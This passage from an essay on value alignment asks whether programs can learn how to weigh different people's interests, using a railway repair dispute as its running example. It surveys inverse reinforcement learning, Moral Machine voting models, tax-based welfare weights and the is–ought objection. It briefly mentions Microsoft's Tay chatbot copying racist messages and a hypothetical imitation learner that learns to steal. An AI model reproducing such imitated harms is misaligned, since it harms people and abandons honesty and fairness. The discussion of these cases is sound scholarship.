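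The simulation contained no human choices, so these results show that the method works if people choose as the model says, but not whether they do. The learner also knew everyone's gains and losses in advance, on a single scale of welfare, and the inferred weights depend heavily on that scale. Suppose the observer recorded that Carla's brother would gain 10 units, when he would really gain 20. When she preferred him to a stranger who would gain 15, she was helping whoever gained more, but the observer mistook this for favouritism. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat some goods as impossible to compare on a common scale, and leave that problem for later work.

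They raise another difficulty that matters for a public body. A father may put his own child first on most days, but should treat all the children alike when chaperoning a school trip. Carla's kindness to her brother at home is therefore poor evidence of how she thinks a railway should treat its neighbours. A program needs to learn from decisions she makes in the role it will take over.

### Asking people for verdicts

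Asking people what someone should do is often quicker than waiting for them to face the decision. Edmond Awad and colleagues did this in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), using a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, with different people or animals dying in each case. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

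Because the site varied the features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one on who survived. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones.

This design avoids some of the trouble with scales, since everyone in the car's path could lose the same thing. But someone who spares a child rather than a pensioner may think that the child matters more, or only that the child has more years to lose, and the survey doesn't show which.

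The site also forced people to choose between potential victims. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave people the option of treating the victims equally whatever their age or sex, and most people took it. So even when people seem to prefer strongly to save the young if they must pick someone, they may not want cars to act on that preference.

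In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision procedure from the survey data, using about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people. For each person, they fitted a model that scores an outcome as a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of children who die. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single model, which can respond to a new crash by choosing the outcome with the highest score. They proved that many standard voting rules would choose the same outcome if the whole population voted, provided that the model describes the voters correctly.

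In tests, the averaged model agreed with a vote among all the individual models about 98% of the time when there were two options, and about 95% when there were ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little compared with holding the vote. The voters may still disagree with each other, because an average can predict which side will win even when the population is divided.

Averaging can also give some voters more influence than others. Models like these assume that everyone's answers contain the same amount of noise, so a person who answers more consistently gets larger weights. If one voter picks the first of two options 98% of the time, and another picks the second 60% of the time, the first voter's score gap is about eight times as large, so she would cancel out about eight people like the second voter. Nobody chose the rule on the grounds that consistent people have thought harder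 about the question, though perhaps they have.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) modelled how people judge autonomous vehicles, drawing on the earlier account of how children learn moral theories from sparse and noisy data.

Most people will never decide whom a car should hit, so it is hard to know how seriously to take their answers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) asked people about decisions they knew well. *WeBuildAI* describes their work with an American nonprofit whose volunteers collect donated food and deliver it to organisations that need it. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipients and staff which of two organisations should get a delivery. The comparisons covered eight features, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food.

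Each participant had a personal model, either fitted to their answers or built from rules they wrote. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, which get points for their place in each ranking, and the staff see the organisations with the most points. When the researchers replayed past donations, this system would have sent food to poorer places than the human dispatchers had, without lengthening the drives.

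Like a simple vote, the points system needs no common scale of utility, but it ignores how much better a participant thinks her first choice is than her second. The system also combined the participants' rankings, not the interests of the people who would eat the food. Each participant had already weighed those interests in whatever way seemed right to her.

### Recovering a decision-maker's rule

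In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) asked whether a program could recover the rule behind many decisions that one person or agency had made on behalf of a group. Their example is the officials who decided whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools was better for medically vulnerable people and worse for students and parents. If the officials were trying to do what was best overall, the program would need to infer what they meant by "best overall" from the decisions they made.

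To make the question manageable, Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the rule is a weighted power mean:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, which must be positive, and w₁ is her weight. The weights add up to 1. The exponent p sets how strongly the rule favours equality between people. When p is 1, the formula gives a weighted sum of the utilities. As p falls, the result depends more and more on whoever is worst off. At p = 0 the formula is undefined and is replaced by the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of that person's weight. Economists call this the Nash rule.

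Suppose the formula weights Ana and Ben equally. As before, night repair gives Ana 10 and Ben 2, and day repair gives Ana 4 and Ben 6.

| Exponent p | What the rule looks at | Night repair | Day repair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus infinity | Only the best-off person | 10 | 6 | Night |
| 1 | The average | 6 | 5 | Night |
| 0 | The product (Nash) | 4.5 | 4.9 | Day |
| −1 | Mostly the worse-off person | 3.3 | 4.8 | Day |
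| Minus infinity | Only the worst-off person | 2 | 4 | Day |

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains that researchers usually keep the exponent p at 1 or below because, when p is under 1, the rule rewards moving utility from people who have more to people who have less. *Optimal Voting* (2026) describes the rule that counts only the best-off person's utility as a measure of unfairness, and includes it mainly for completeness.

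Now suppose Carla chooses night repair. If she gives Ana and Ben equal weight, her exponent must be above about 0.3, because with any lower exponent she would have chosen day repair. But she might instead be using the Nash rule with a weight of 0.6 on Ana, which would also lead her to choose night repair. So we can't tell from this one decision whether she cares about the total or is partial to Ana.

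A second dispute could show whether Carla wants the highest total or uses the Nash rule with more weight on Ana. Suppose next month's plans reverse the positions, so that one gives Ana 2 and Ben 10, and the other gives Ana 6 and Ben 4. Carla will choose the first plan if she wants the highest total, and the second if she uses the weighted Nash rule. With enough varied decisions, a program can estimate both the exponent and the weights.

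Pardeshi and colleagues worked out how many comparisons a program needs. If the weights are already known, the number grows with the logarithm of the population. If the program also has to learn the weights, the number grows with the population multiplied by its logarithm. Going from a village of 100 people to a town of 10,000 doubles the first requirement and multiplies the second by 200. They say the computation could be impractical for an entire country.

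They also tried the method on the food-donation data, using the scores from 18 participants' models as utilities. They chose an exponent and a set of weights, used these to produce noisy verdicts, and checked whether the program could recover the exponent and weights from the verdicts. The estimates improved with more data and less noise. When the verdicts were pairwise comparisons, the program had more trouble recovering an exponent of −1.62 than one of 1.62, probably because changing a negative exponent affects the rule's fit to the verdicts less.

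So the program can recover a rule of this form if the official follows one, but this doesn't show whether real officials do. If Carla chose night repair because the mayor takes Ana's train, the program would still output an exponent and label it as her idea of fairness.

The method also needs everyone's utilities in advance, and its results depend heavily on their units. In the smaller units used earlier for Ben's utility, night repair gives him 6 and day repair gives him 18. If the program still assumes equal weights, Carla's decision now implies an exponent below about −0.4. The same decision that seemed to show her leaning towards the total in the old units now seems to show her giving priority to whoever is worse off.

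Also letting the program fit the weights solves only part of this problem. Unless Carla considers only the best-off or worst-off person, the program will find the same exponent in both sets of units. But the change in Ben's units will change his fitted weight, so a low weight needn't mean that she thinks Ben matters less.

A table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) shows how much comparison between people's utilities each rule requires if it must also meet some standard conditions, such as treating everyone alike. If we can't compare utilities at all, no rule meets the conditions, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed. Every rule in the power-mean family except the sum, the minimum and the maximum requires utilities with a common unit and a meaningful zero. A program that learns Carla's exponent from her decisions must therefore assume the most demanding kind of comparison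 in advance.

### Reading weights from taxes

Economists apply a similar technique to governments, called the inverse-optimum method. In the usual theory of taxation, they start with welfare weights and work out the best tax schedule. In the inverse method, they start with a country's existing tax schedule, assume that the government thinks it is the best available, and work out what the weights must be.

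Suppose a government could take one more dollar from each high earner, but would collect only 60 cents for every dollar they lost because some of them would work less. If it leaves the tax alone because it thinks the current rate is right, it must value a dollar for a high earner at 60 cents of revenue, which gives high earners a weight of 0.6. Suppose also that giving each low earner another dollar would cost $1.20, because some of them would work less too. If the government thinks that rate is right as well, low earners have a weight of 1.2, twice that of high earners.

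In *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, Nathaniel Hendren (2020) estimated from American data that gains to poor people should count for roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to rich people. He can interpret this ratio as the price at which the tax system can move money between rich and poor, rather than as anyone's moral opinion.

The method works in dollars, so it doesn't need to measure utility. But a dollar may count for more in a poor person's hands because she needs it more or because the government gives her interests priority, and the tax schedule shows only the combined effect. The weights also depend on estimates of how people respond to taxes. If economists found that the government would collect 80 cents from that extra dollar, the high earners' weight would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 even if politicians' priorities stayed the same.

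### Learning what people value

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) apply IRL directly to moral values in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program first learns what each value means in practice from how strongly experts think one course of action fits the value better than another. It then infers from a person's actions how much weight she puts on each value.

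Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted twice, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway, even though it is worse on the value she cares about more. The researchers warn that readers should interpret such weights with care, because the weights depend on the units in which the program measures each value.

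They tested the method on simulated agents. In a burning building, agents weighed professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against "proximity", meaning saving lives at almost any risk. The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002. On a map based on Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. One driver put no weight on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The program's estimates were about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

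This happened because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights fit the same driving. The mistake is harmless while the driver stays on those roads. It could matter if somebody took the estimates as her opinion on how a city should weigh fuel against time, or used them where fast roads waste fuel.

These weights apply to values, but settling Ana and Ben's dispute requires weights on people. The researchers suggest that a program might combine individual value systems by a similar method, but say this would require a cardinal representation of each one, meaning numbers whose differences have a definite size. That would raise the question of scale again.

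Two related studies account for differences between people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) groups people whose comparisons suggest similar priorities, because a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to sequences of decisions and learn a separate policy for each group. That works well if each group can have its own policy, but a town whose residents all live beside one railway line still has to choose a single schedule.

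An earlier project did produce a single policy. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, used IRL to learn norms from several demonstrators, then asked a user to compare pairs of outcomes until the program had learned how to trade the norms off. The trade-off follows that user's preferences, so if the user is Ben, Ana has grounds to object.

### Who weighs the judges?

All these methods require choosing whose judgements to use, and people disagree. Suppose that, of three people who have considered the railway dispute, two think Ben's interests should count the same as Ana's and the third thinks they should count three times as much. With the original utilities, night repair is the better option as long as Ben's weight is less than 1.5 times Ana's.

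Even if each judge has an equal say, the result depends on how their opinions are combined. If we average Ben's weight relative to Ana's, we get (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.67, and the crews work by day. If we average Ana's weight relative to Ben's, we get (1 + 1 + ⅓)/3, or about 0.78. Ben then counts for about 1.29 times as much as Ana, and the crews work at night. A majority vote also favours night. The judges' opinions are the same in each case, so the choice of method has to be based on something other than those opinions.

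Perhaps the judges shouldn't have an equal say, since some may know more about broken sleep and others may live beside the line. The *WeBuildAI* researchers faced this problem because staff, recipients, volunteers and donors had different experience and stakes. They asked participants how much each group's vote should count and averaged the answers, which gave the staff the most weight. This was reasonable, but the researchers still had to decide whose answers to average and how much each should count. Putting that decision to a vote would have required weights for that vote too.

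The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner proposed a way to end this regress in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). Each judge assigns a weight to every judge's opinion, including her own, then replaces her opinion with the weighted average. If the judges keep doing this, and each gives some weight to the others, their opinions converge.

Suppose Carla thinks Ben should count the same as Ana, and her colleague Dev thinks he should count twice as much. They repeatedly average their opinions. Carla gives 0.8 of the weight to her own opinion and 0.2 to Dev's, while Dev gives 0.6 to his own and 0.4 to Carla's. They converge on counting Ben 1.33 times as much as Ana, so the crews work at night. But if Dev gives 0.9 to his own opinion and 0.1 to Carla's, they converge on 1.67, and the crews work by day. The procedure reaches an answer without an outside authority, but it gives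 more influence to people who put more weight on their own opinions. It also gives Carla no reason to keep averaging once she sees where it is leading.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a psychological version of the same process. In their model, a child moves her moral weights towards those of the people she values, and her weights in turn affect whom she values. The process starts with φ, her attachment to her caregiver. If this attachment is strong, she adopts her caregiver's weights, and if it is weak, she ends up nearer the average of her group. The researchers suggest building machines that learn morality in this way, but somebody would have to choose the machine's first attachment. Their discussion shows how much could depend on that choice, because a learner could absorb a demagogue's contempt for outsiders by the same process that lets her absorb a saint's impartiality.

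Defenders of this view can reply that the problem is smaller than it looks, because people may disagree much less about weights than about interests. Ana wants night repair and Ben wants day repair, but both might accept that a night's sleep matters more than a few extra minutes on a bus. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give a reason to expect this. People in the same culture may disagree about whose sibling should get help, because each cares most about their own, but still agree about how much siblings matter.

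The Moral Machine data offer some support. Awad and colleagues looked at six characteristics of their respondents, including sex, income, politics and religion, and found that none of them divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both leaned towards sparing women, though women did so more strongly. Countries differed more. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. People thus tended to agree about the direction of a preference but disagree about its strength, which a weight has to measure.

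*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs et al., 2017) provides some evidence from taxes, using the inverse-optimum method to infer weights from party manifestos. The weights differed surprisingly little from one party to another, or from those implied by the existing tax system. All the parties gave middle earners more weight than the poor, which few moral theories would recommend. The researchers think political considerations explain this pattern better than broad agreement about fairness. Parties that compete for the same voters can publish similar plans without sharing a view of what people deserve.

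Judges might also come to agree over time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society in which people began by favouring their relatives and their own group. In each generation, a quarter of them formed an attachment to someone chosen at random and adjusted their principles to fit. Impartial principles became dominant within three generations, or in about ten when people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often. Later attachments within the group didn't reverse the change, although in other simulations hatred of particular people narrowed a learner's concern. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they show how moral views could converge, but not that they will.

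How much agreement the program needs depends on the decision. If every judge put Ben's weight between 1.1 and 1.3 times Ana's, night repair would win under any sensible way of combining their views, and nobody would have to rank the judges. If the weights ranged from 1.4 to 1.6 times Ana's, the judges would agree even more closely in percentage terms, but the railway would still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

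## The objection that facts about desires cannot settle what people owe each other

If all the railway's judges, including Ana and Ben, came to agree that Ben's interests should count for 1.2 times as much as Ana's, the program would have learned exactly which weights people think it should use. Critics of the last two views would say this still doesn't establish which weights it should use, because everyone could be wrong.

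Their argument has four steps:

1. By watching people and asking them questions, a program can learn what each of them wants, does and believes.
2. A verdict on whether Ana's interest or Ben's should give way is a claim about what someone ought to do.
3. No claim about what someone ought to do follows from facts alone.
4. So no amount of watching and asking will yield the verdict by itself.

The third step comes from David Hume, writing in 1739. Philosophers call the gap between claims about what is and claims about what ought to be the is–ought gap. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies it to IRL. He argues that somebody still has to choose the examples a machine learns from, although some researchers had hoped that learning good conduct from examples would save them from writing down moral principles. Somebody must decide, for instance, who counts as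 a moral expert and whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths. And because people can be mistaken both in what they do and in what they believe, a machine can't become ethical just by learning from their choices.

Gabriel also separates what is good for people from what they are entitled to. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Punishing an innocent man might prevent a riot, but it would still wrong him. So even a machine with complete information about everyone's interests would need a way to manage trade-offs between different people's interests and claims.

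The strength of a person's claim needn't match the strength of anyone's desire. If the railway promised residents of Ben's street last year that it would stop working at night, Ben has a claim against the railway, even if a new survey shows that the noise bothers him less than the bus bothers Ana. The program could learn about the promise and how much people resent broken promises, but those facts alone wouldn't settle how far the promise should bind the railway.

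### Imitating people or starting from principles

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give the third step a formal statement. (This is Tae Wan Kim, not the Kim who modelled people's judgements about self-driving cars.) For any conclusion c and the full set of premises p behind it:

(Nc and Gc) → Np

A conclusion is normative if it concerns what someone ought to do or what is right. If all the premises are purely factual, then either the conclusion isn't normative or the premises don't support its normative part.

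The condition about grounding rules out a logical trick for deriving an "ought" from a fact. "Ana takes the express" entails "Ana takes the express or Ben ought to move house." This conclusion contains an "ought", but the fact about Ana supports only its first half.

Kim and his co-authors then distinguish mimetic alignment, which gives a machine values by copying what people do or say they value, from anchored alignment, which ties the machine's behaviour to things that matter in their own right, such as honesty, fairness or health. An anchored machine would be honest even where a mimetic one would copy the average person's dishonesty. Their main example of imitation going wrong is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began sending similar replies, and Microsoft shut it down.

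*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) makes the same point with a simulated shop. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, and being caught shoplifting is worth −100. Buying the trinket gains her 30. Stealing it gains her 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so theft gains her more whenever that chance is below 30%. A program that perfectly inferred what such shoppers want would learn to steal, so better inference wouldn't help.

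Many systems combine imitation with some anchoring. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues point out that it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street, so its polite behavior depended partly on whom the designers chose for it to watch. A program trained on Carla's past schedules also depends on such a choice. The railway picks her because it thinks she is fair, and the program can't learn from her decisions that she is.

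In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) prefer to use moral principles to determine what to check, and observation to check it. In one of their examples, an ambulance driver wants to use her siren on every trip, urgent or not, because it gets her there sooner. One of their principles is that her reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted as she does, so a siren would still have to save time if every ambulance used one on every trip. If a survey shows that other drivers would then start ignoring sirens, her plan fails the test, because the principle makes their reaction morally relevant.

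This works well for ambulances but less well for Ana and Ben. Another principle is to maximise total utility among the actions that pass the other tests. Kim and colleagues accept that one could instead argue for maximising the utility of whoever is worst off, or for some mixture, but they choose the sum because it is simpler and often close enough. The sum and the minimum favour different schedules for Ana and Ben, so the railway needs an answer to the question they set aside. A third principle forbids interfering with other people's legitimate plans without their consent. On a plain reading, night repair interferes with Ben's plan to sleep and day repair interferes with Ana's plan to catch her train, unless living beside a railway or buying a ticket counts as consent.

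They say they aren't trying to defend these principles in detail. Still, their argument that a machine needs a moral principle from somewhere is much stronger than any reason they give for thinking their own principles would determine the weights.

### Norms that a reward function can miss

Arnold and his co-authors think that a reward function leaves out much of what people use to judge one another, including intentions, reasons, norms, and what someone would have done in other circumstances. If Ben asks why he has to lose his sleep, a program that copies Carla can report that she usually picks night work in cases like this. That explains the program's decision, but Ben was asking for a justification. He might also want to know whether the railway would have made the same choice if Ana had lived beside the line, and the past schedules may contain no such case.

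They also construct an example in which no standard reward function captures a simple norm. In the railway example, suppose Carla takes turns, alternating between night and day jobs. Standard IRL assumes that rewards depend only on the current situation and the action taken. Any such reward function has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If the program's description of the situation covers the state of the track but not the time of the last job, this policy will pick the same schedule whenever the track is in the same state, so it can't take turns as Carla does. A reward function that made both schedules equally good would be consistent with her behaviour, but it wouldn't lead the program to alternate.

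The obvious fix is to include the time of the last job in the description. Arnold and colleagues accept that this works, but point out that somebody has to know which parts of the past are morally relevant. If the description recorded everything, no situation would ever occur twice, and the program couldn't apply what it had learned in one situation to another. They suggest writing norms explicitly in a logical language and letting the program pursue reward only in ways that respect those norms as far as possible.

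They also think a machine could use methods other than IRL to learn some of these rules by observing people. So the example counts against one way of recording what people do, not against learning from it. The is–ought objection is more general, because even a perfect record of Carla's turn-taking rule would not establish whether she should follow it.

### If every mind were readable

This objection is different from the claim that nobody can measure Ben's loss against Ana's gain, though the two are easy to confuse. The economist Lionel Robbins made both points in the 1930s when he attacked a popular argument for taxing the rich. The argument was that an extra pound means less to someone who already has many, so moving money from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction.

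Robbins (1932), in *The Significance of Economic Science*, replied that this compares one person's satisfaction with another's, and that such comparisons are "essentially normative". If two economists disagree about whether A prefers bread to pork, they can ask A or watch what he buys. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, no observation can settle it. Even a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. And if a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we might find his view hateful but couldn't prove it wrong.

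A claim can be impossible to check without being a value judgement. Nobody can check whether Julius Caesar had a headache when he crossed the Rubicon, but whether he had one is still a question of fact. Robbins may have shown that comparisons of different people's satisfaction are guesses, but it takes more argument to show that they are value judgements.

Robbins also wrote that even if we could measure satisfaction and show that a policy increased the total, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to carry it out, because that would take for granted that we have a duty to increase the total.

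Suppose a brain scanner could measure benefits and losses to Ana and Ben on a single scale, and it found that with night repair Ana would gain 6 units and Ben would lose 4. Two people could accept this result and still disagree, because one thinks the railway should create the most benefit and chooses night repair, while the other thinks it should keep its promise to Ben's street and chooses day repair. They disagree about whether a gain to one person makes up for a loss to another, which the scanner cannot measure.

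Many economists thought Robbins had ruled out comparisons of satisfaction between people, but he later denied this. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, quotes a 1938 article in which he called himself a provisional utilitarian and said that political calculations should treat people as equals. He thought economists should keep assuming that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, as long as they admitted that the assumption was "more ethical than scientific".

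### Adding the missing premise

Robbins's advice suggests an easy way to meet the objection. If the argument from people's desires to a schedule lacks a moral premise, we can add one:

- Night repair gives the higher sum of preference satisfaction.
- The railway ought to do whatever gives the highest sum.
- So the railway ought to repair the track at night.

The argument is now valid. The data support the first line, and the second line is the bridging premise. If we replace that premise with "the railway ought to do whatever is best for the person who ends up worse off", the same data support day repair. Harsanyi's theorem also relies on bridging premises, because its conditions on the social ranking are themselves claims about how a society ought to choose.

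Kim and colleagues analyse the voting system built from the Moral Machine data in the same way. On their reading, the program finds the option people give the most points to, and its designers assume that this option is the right thing to do. Kim and colleagues accept that the reasoning is valid but doubt the assumption, recalling that delegates in Pennsylvania once voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. They also note in their 2019 paper that the designers claimed only to make "credible" decisions, not ethical ones.

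That later paper also doubts whether any method of combining preferences can escape the fallacy of deriving an "ought" from an "is". This seems too strong, given what the same authors had said a year earlier. An argument that openly states its bridging premise doesn't commit the fallacy. The premise may be false, but that is a different fault and open to debate.

In 2018 Kim and his co-authors considered a less contentious bridging premise, "machines ought to have our values", and gave two reasons to reject it. Research on behaviour finds that most people cheat a little, so a machine with our values would cheat too. They also called the premise self-defeating, because we don't want even other people to have all the values we see in them.

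Neither reason quite works if "our values" means what we approve of. People who cheat a little often disapprove of cheating, so a machine that shared their values would disapprove of it too. Wanting machines to be better than we are isn't self-defeating either. But this changes the premise from "do as we do" to "do as we think right", and some societies have thought slavery was right.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, drop the charge of self-defeat and say instead that the problem returns at a deeper level, because we can ask what facts justify the claim that machines ought to imitate us. By their own argument, no facts alone could justify it. But the same is true of every moral principle, including theirs, so this can't be a special defect of the claim about machines. Anyone who builds a machine on that claim still owes us a moral argument for it.

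How much argument the bridging premise needs depends on how many people the machine serves. If Ana is the only person affected, the premise can be as simple as "other things being equal, give Ana what she wants", which few people would dispute, and the data supply nearly everything else. If Ben is affected too, "give people what they want" no longer determines a schedule. The premise must then include a rule for combining their interests, which is what we hoped the program would learn.

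Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games only move the is–ought gap, even though the machine begins without knowing what people want and never treats its current guess as final. The designers assume that a person's values take the form of a utility function, and use her behaviour to work out which one. The machine can revise its estimate of that function, but it can't represent the possibility that she has none. Spizzirri thinks that possibility is real, because he follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

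Spizzirri calls the assumption of a utility function a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice, but this conflates two assumptions. Psychologists can test whether Ana's preferences are consistent enough to fit a utility function. The moral commitment is the rule that the machine's reward equals hers, a bridging premise that the designers have written into the game. When the machine has two principals, the designers have to write in a combined reward, including its weights.

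The machine could also be uncertain about the weights, and it could reduce its uncertainty about which weights Carla favours by asking her. Her answers would help it learn which weights are right only if it also assumed something about how well she can tell which are right.

Spizzirri accepts that Russell's version of the assistance game is a real improvement on ordinary IRL, but he hopes for systems whose values keep developing through their dealings with people, with no fixed target. It is hard to see how this would close the is–ought gap. He objects to regular retraining because newer data are still only data, but a machine's dealings with people are also only facts, however long they go on.

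### Moral judgements as evidence

Perhaps people's moral judgements are evidence about what people owe each other, rather than premises in a proof, as the critics have treated them so far. Scientists usually reason from evidence that doesn't logically imply their conclusions. For example, a thermometer reading of 39°C is a good reason to think a child has a fever, even though the thermometer could be broken.

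In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross wrote that ethics has to work from what thoughtful and educated people are convinced is right, much as natural science works from what people observe with their senses. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson later built a program on this idea. Professional ethicists specify which action is preferable in particular cases and how far each action satisfies or violates various duties, and the program searches for a general principle that fits their answers.

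Kim and colleagues answer that we could find out whether ethicists are reliable only by comparing their verdicts with the correct principles. We can't do that without knowing the principles, and if we knew them, we wouldn't need the ethicists. They add that ethicists disagree with each other, and their 2021 paper cites experiments in which ethicists were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as everyone else.

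The experiments are a serious worry, but the dilemma isn't convincing. We can check a thermometer in ice water and boiling water, whose temperatures we know, and then use it on a child whose temperature we don't know. Similarly, we might check moral judges on cases where we are confident, and distrust anyone who sees nothing wrong with slavery. A judge who passes could teach us something about cases where we are unsure, such as railway schedules.

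The comparison does show where the moral assumption comes in. Say that two of three judges favour night repair and one favours day repair. The program starts with no view, and assumes that each judge, independently of the others, is right 70% of the time. The odds in favour of night repair are then:

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 7/3

This gives night repair a 70% chance of being right. Suppose the program assumes instead that people are right only 30% of the time on questions like this, perhaps because most of them share a prejudice against people who live beside railways. The same three answers then give night repair a 30% chance.

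Asking more judges can't establish whether they are reliable. If 30 judges split 20 to 10 in favour of night repair, a program that assumes each judge is more likely to be right than wrong can put the odds in favour of night repair at nearly 5,000 to 1, while a program that assumes the opposite can put the same odds on day repair. As with the noise in people's choices, estimating a moral judge's reliability requires a case where the right answer is already known.

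The evidential reply therefore also needs a bridging premise, that people's moral judgements tend to be right, at least when those people are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. This is much easier to accept than "maximise the sum", and it doesn't fix the weights in advance. If it is true, a program can learn from people how much Ben should count, with the same kind of uncertainty that it has about anything else. This is the best reply to the objection, but its weakness is that the cases we are confident about are mostly easy. A judge who knows that slavery is wrong may have no special insight into whether Ben should count for 1.4 or 1.6 times as much as Ana.

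### Whether moral facts are a kind of natural fact

A bolder reply is that the third step of the critics' argument is false. Ethical naturalists believe that moral facts are facts about the natural world that science can study. The usual comparison is with water. Water is H₂O, so anyone who finds H₂O in a glass has found water, even though nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of the word "water". Perhaps being right is likewise the same thing as doing the most for people's well-being. If so, anyone who discovers that night repair does the most for people's well-being has discovered that it is right, and needs no extra moral premise.

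The formal statement by Kim and his co-authors does not rule this out. They assume that we can sort statements into factual and normative ones, but naturalists think some statements are both.

But a naturalist still has to find out which natural fact rightness is. Chemists could identify water with H₂O because people already agreed about which samples were water, whereas people disagree about which acts are right. One naturalist might identify rightness with the greatest total well-being, and another with the greatest well-being for whoever is worst off. Ana's friends and Ben's friends would then offer different schedules as clear cases of the right thing to do. Naturalism may be true, but the railway would need to settle the same disagreement before it could use naturalism to choose a schedule.

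Spizzirri gives a similar answer to moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths. He argues that realists disagree radically about what these truths are, and that we would need some way to know that a machine had learned them and not just the habits of the people it had watched. He presents realism as a way to deny the is–ought gap, but a realist can accept the gap. Ross, for example, held that right and wrong are not natural properties, so he could accept it and still think we know a good deal about morality. Spizzirri does concede that if realism is true, giving machines the right values becomes a problem of estimation, which is roughly what the evidential reply concluded.

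Gabriel also considers constructivists, such as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who think moral truths result from reasoning in the right way. On their view, designers should give a machine the right procedure and let it work out the answers. He replies that constructivists disagree about the procedure too, and that data about behaviour can't settle which one is right. His own proposal also relies on procedures, but ones that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

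### What children show

Children learn right from wrong by watching adults, hearing stories, and getting into trouble, without first being given a premise that links facts to obligations. If a child can come to know that cruelty is wrong in this way, a machine might be able to as well.

Kim and colleagues touch on this objection when they discuss training machines with rewards. A parent who praises a child for sharing already believes that sharing is right. Praise is a good way to teach a value, they say, but it doesn't justify that value. For example, the children of slave owners learned to accept slavery in much the same way as other children learned to share.

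Children are excellent evidence that a learner can acquire decent moral views from experience. For an engineer this may be what matters most, since a machine that reliably behaved like a well-brought-up adult would be a great achievement, whatever philosophers thought of the basis for its views. But the fact that a learner got its views from us can't settle whether they are correct.

The critics don't discuss a harder version of this point. People, including the critics, also learn moral beliefs from others. If learning from other people disqualifies a machine's views about Ana and Ben, it should disqualify ours too.

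They could reply that we can have reasons for holding a belief besides how we acquired it. A woman whose parents taught her that some jobs are unsuitable for women can ask whether that is fair, compare it with her other beliefs, and change her mind. Those other beliefs also came from experience, but she isn't simply reporting what her parents thought. A machine might be able to do the same. It would need to be able to reject some of the judgements it had learned, perhaps including those of its users, and a program designed only to predict people's verdicts doesn't need to do that.

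### People who have learned to expect little

The objection has practical consequences when people's desires have adjusted to what they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had hard lives and few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than people who grew up in better circumstances. They may want less because they mistakenly believe they aren't entitled to more.

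Suppose the railway has to run a generator every night, either at Ben's end of the street or at the other end, where Ella and two of her relatives live. Everyone at the chosen end will lose an hour's sleep a night. Ben would pay $8 a night to avoid this. Ella and her relatives grew up beside a motorway and have never had quiet bedrooms. They are no poorer than Ben, but each would pay only $2. A program that measures people's interests by what they would pay puts the cost at $8 for Ben's end and $6 for Ella's, so it places the generator at Ella's end, where three people lose sleep instead of one.

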